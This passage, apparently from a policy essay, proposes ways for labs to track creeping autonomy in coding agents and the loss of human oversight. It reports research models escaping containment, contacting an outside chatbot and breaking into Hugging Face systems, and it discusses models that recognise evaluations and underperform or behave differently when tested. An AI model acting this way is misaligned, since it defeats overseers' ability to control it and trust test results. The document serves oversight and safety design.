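Anthropic has also tracked its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are encouraging, but they would look much the same if staff had also become worse at noticing a rare dangerous action.

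OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out controls for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. During research the model has no internet access. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-review, which has a second agent judge risky actions. Because the safety reviews happen when a model changes stage, a lab would need another trigger to review permissions that grow in small steps within one stage.

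OpenAI also measures how fast it can stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails.

The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and decide how to respond. On 20 September 2026, a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working until someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If that person had decided immediately to stop the run and a 35-second halt had worked, the run would have ended after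 about 19 minutes. A lab can learn how long the whole sequence takes only by running a drill, because on paper the automatic shutdown would have worked.

### What makes a lab review a model again

Most formal reassessments begin with a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI applied the second rule in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Other labs' safety policies have a similar structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt deployment or development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

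Capability thresholds make sense for dangers such as automated hacking, but they can miss growing autonomy. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs it), its tools and its environment. A new default or a longer time limit changes the harness but not the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to what is needed. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model covered by the EU rules if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training, a serious incident, and new integrations that materially increase risk. An agent's growing access to other systems could count as such an integration.

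For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. This rule is sound because small gains in capability should add up until OpenAI revises the report. But an agent could gain ten permissions while its underlying model stayed the same, and OpenAI might not notice during the six-monthly check.

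Under the framework, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A lab could extend this to oversight by adding a condition about people, for example that users see fewer than half of an agent's consequential actions before they happen.

Safety cases could eventually contain such conditions, but they are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its initial guidelines cover training runs rather than the permissions of finished products.

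System cards have a similar limitation. A system card is a report on a model's test results that a lab publishes when it launches the model. If the lab changes an agent's default settings two months later, there is no launch to prompt a new system card.

Labs can review many permissions when they have to. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume and reduced standing privileges, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If labs also triggered such a review whenever enough changes had accumulated, they would not have to wait for an incident.

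### The legal duty to reassess a changed system

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and to repeat this "conformity assessment" after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements, so a provider that removed an approval step could have to assess the whole system again.

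The original assessment gives regulators a fixed point for comparison. However, the definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding up several changes that each leave the system compliant. The duty covers only high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, so it would usually not cover a general coding agent. A customer that substantially modifies a provider's high-risk system can take on the provider's obligations.

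California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The developer must also explain how it decides what counts as substantial. A lab can still adopt a stricter test of its own.

### An illustrative tracking record

The record below is a hypothetical example. A lab would fill it in for every release of an agent, using the same definitions each time. Here, a consequential action is one that deletes data, spends money, changes someone's access, or sends or publishes something.

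| Item | What the lab records |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Every type of action the agent can take without asking, including those that saved allow rules permit |
| Defaults | What happens if the user chooses nothing, and how many sessions run that way |
| Longest unattended run | The time limit, and the longest runs in ordinary use |
| Actions seen first | The share of consequential actions that a person must approve before they happen |
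| Planted actions caught | The share of harmless imitations of dangerous actions that people refuse |
| Reversibility | The share of consequential actions that nobody can undo |
| Time to stop | The time from the start of a fault to a complete halt, measured in drills |
| Automated checks | The share of the same planted actions that software blocks |

Two of these items combine into a rough measure of human coverage, the share of dangerous actions that people would stop in advance:

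human coverage = share of actions seen first × share of dangerous actions caught when seen

If users see every consequential action but catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, human coverage is 13.6%. If they see half of the actions and catch 40% of the dangerous ones among them, coverage is 20%. The second product protects its users better with half as many approval requests, provided that users really do pay more attention when there are fewer requests, which the lab has to test.

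The formula assumes that dangerous actions are equally common among the actions people see and those they don't. Coverage rises from 20% to 36% if the half of actions the agent asks about contains 90% of the dangerous ones, and falls to 8% if it contains only 20% of them. The lab can avoid this assumption by planting imitations of dangerous actions among all consequential actions, including those that would normally run without a prompt, and counting how many of the imitations people stop.

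Labs need to track automated checks separately from human ones, because automated checks can hide the loss of human ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers raised the stop rate by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone, so a lab that tracked only the combined rate would hardly notice if people no longer checked at all. The lab would then be relying on auto mode's classifier without knowing it, and if the classifier later failed, no person would be checking what it missed.

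### Four releases compared with one reference

Suppose a lab has fully reviewed one version of a coding agent. Before planning further releases, it decides how far each measure may move without another full review. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Full review if | Reference | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unattended run | Over 90 min | 30 min | 30 min | 45 min | 80 min | 80 min |
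| Actions seen first | Counted in coverage | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Planted actions caught when seen | Counted in coverage | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 40% |
| Human coverage | Below 14% | 20% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.2% | 20% |
| Actions nobody can undo | Over 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Time to stop | Over 4 min | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Planted actions blocked by software | Below 80% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
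| Result | | Reviewed | Passes | Passes | Full review | Passes |

In release 1, the agent stops asking before it overwrites project files. Release 2 adds allow rules, and release 3 permits longer runs and commands on test servers. None of the three cuts human coverage by more than 15% from the previous release, so all three would pass a 15% limit on each release's drop. By release 3, however, coverage is 34% below the reference, which exceeds the 30% limit on the total drop. The automated checks improved over the same releases, so a lab that looked only at those would think the product was getting safer.

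The lab could now review the whole product, and release 3 would become the new reference if it passed. In this example, the lab instead withdraws release 3 and ships release 4, which has the same features but groups related requests and explains their combined effect. Users see fewer actions and catch more of the dangerous ones. People may read a new kind of prompt more carefully at first, so the lab should repeat the test a few months later.

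Permissions and defaults are not in the second table because they can't be expressed as a number. The lab could list in advance the changes to them that would each be enough to require a full review, such as granting access to a live database or letting a classifier decide every approval by default.

The test of users has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. The lab would need to plant about 470 imitations in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in human coverage from 20% to 13.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a product with many thousands of users. A small company that adapts an agent for its own staff would have to combine several releases or accept a less precise measurement.

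Tests that plant a single command also miss harm that builds up over a long run. OpenAI has concluded that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, because the intent may be visible only in the whole sequence. Some planted tests should therefore spread the harm over several steps that each look harmless.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

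A lab could fill in part of this record without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it consults people, and how well people can see what it is doing.

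Seven of the ten received the highest autonomy score on consulting people, meaning their agents never asked the user. The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.30 on the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to assess.

In AutoGen, a developer can set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". A program can easily find a change from "always" to "never", even if the release notes omit it, but this method can miss other losses of oversight. An agent set to "always" can still continue after a delay if the developer has also supplied an automatic reply. The user then has a limited time to object, rather than having to approve the action, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the older scale of automation. A user may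 also approve one agent's actions while several others act without asking anyone.

Code inspection takes little enough effort to repeat for every release, so it suits the permissions and defaults in the record. But a three-point scale for each attribute is too coarse to show gradual change. If the longest run increased from ten minutes to four hours, the score would stay the same because both runs have a limit. Code inspection also can't show whether users read the prompts.

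### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. To earn one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, with evidence that the agent operates at the stated level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit organisation or a company, and it would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

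One proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, measures how much help an agent needs. Suppose the agent must complete 80% of a set of tasks. It first works alone. If it reaches 80%, it receives the highest autonomy level, with the user as an observer. If it falls short, a user starts answering its requests for approval, then gives feedback, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds.

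This would give customers and other developers an outside opinion, which a lab's internal record can't provide. But the test partly measures capability, which the same proposal treats as separate from autonomy. A better model in an unchanged product might complete more tasks alone and move up a level without being given any new freedom.

A level also shows the user's role, not how well the user performs it. Two agents could hold the same certificate for the approver role while their users caught 5% and 40% of dangerous actions. According to the proposal itself, an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries similar risks to an agent that needs none. Certificates would be more useful if they included the results of planted tests and lapsed when the accumulated change passed a published limit.

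### Who keeps the record and who can reverse a default

The team that builds an agent should supply the data but not own the record, because fewer prompts usually make its product more popular. OpenAI already separates these roles for dangerous capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends safeguards. Company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A similar group could own the record and decide when a release needs a full review.

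Restoring a stricter default should be easier than loosening one. A lab could let a named safety lead restore the previous default immediately and require the product team to justify changing it again. A mistaken reversal would make users answer some unnecessary prompts for a few days, whereas if nobody had this power, a harmful default would stay in place while people argued about the evidence. The lab would still need to watch for too many reversals, since unnecessary prompts also wear down users' attention.

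OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Labs could keep a similar public log of changes to their agents' default settings, so that users could see every change since the last full review that removed a human decision.

Customers also need some of this authority. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes controls that let a company's administrators choose which outside services its staff can connect to Claude. Users can grant access to information once or permanently. The record should count permanent grants separately because they can outlast the task they were made for.

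Outsiders could check whether the lab's figures are right. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could rerun the planted tests and confirm that the reference version had not changed. However, they need OpenAI's permission to enter more than OpenAI needs their good opinion, so a legal right of access would be stronger. OpenAI has backed two related California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

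### Agents that labs cannot see

The record works best for products that a lab runs itself. When customers build their own agents, Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so it can't measure how long those agents run unattended. It may also miss a customer's review step, so an agent that seems to act alone could be sending every draft to an employee to check.

Part of the record would therefore have to come from the customer. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar division, in which developers design agents that help people stay attentive, and the organisations using them handle training and rotation. The lab could report its permissions, defaults and automated detection rates, while the customer could run planted tests and stopping drills on the finished system. Many customers would not do this unless a contract, an insurer or a regulator required it,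 and those with the weakest oversight are probably the least likely to volunteer.

### Gamed measures and commercial pressure

Companies already use autonomy scores for purposes that can conflict with oversight. GitKraken measures how deeply developers have adopted AI with its *Agent Autonomy Score*, which rates them from 0 to 100 on how often they run AI sessions with ten or more tool calls. VirtusLab has a score of the same name, the percentage of tasks completed without human intervention, and its guide says that it expects teams at a certain stage of maturity to measure it. Neither score is harmful in itself, and VirtusLab also asks teams to record flawed and blocked runs. But if managers set targets for these scores, they will be counting a fall in human involvement as progress.

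A lab could also improve its record without improving oversight. Suppose an agent takes 100 consequential actions and a person sees 50 of them before the agent takes them. If the lab reclassifies 40 of the unseen actions as routine, the share seen rises from 50% to 83%, even though people see no more actions than before. To prevent this, the lab should keep the reference version's definition of "consequential" and recalculate old figures whenever it adopts a new definition. Planted actions that become easier to spot would also inflate the record, so the assessors should choose some of them.

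Competition tempts labs to relax a limit when it would delay a release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposes common rules under which developers must show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

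Shared rules would also help with the record, since no lab would be the only one bringing back approval prompts. But those rules could end up only as strict as the least careful lab would accept. If a lab published its own limits before its results, it would at least be obvious when it had changed them.

### Models that recognise a test

Some measurements depend on the agent behaving normally while the lab is watching. Even the lowest of OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control includes models that can tell, if prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. An agent that recognised an assisted evaluation might ask for approval more often than it does in normal use, and so receive a certificate for a lower level of autonomy than it has with users.

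This problem affects planted actions less if separate software changes the text of a prompt after the agent has produced it, as in Anthropic's experiment. The agent then has no part in the test, which measures only the person. Stopping drills are harder to protect, because a model that recognised a drill might stop more readily than it would in an emergency. The lab should therefore run these drills on a system that halts output without the model's cooperation, as Control Room does.

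Ordinary use is the best check on the agent's own behaviour. OpenAI replays records of real Codex work to study a model's tendencies before staff use it more widely, according to 日本時事新聞. A lab could also compare how often an agent stops to ask a question in tests and in everyday sessions of similar difficulty. If it asks in 10% of test runs but 4% of everyday sessions, the lab should enter the 4% in the record and find out why the two differ.
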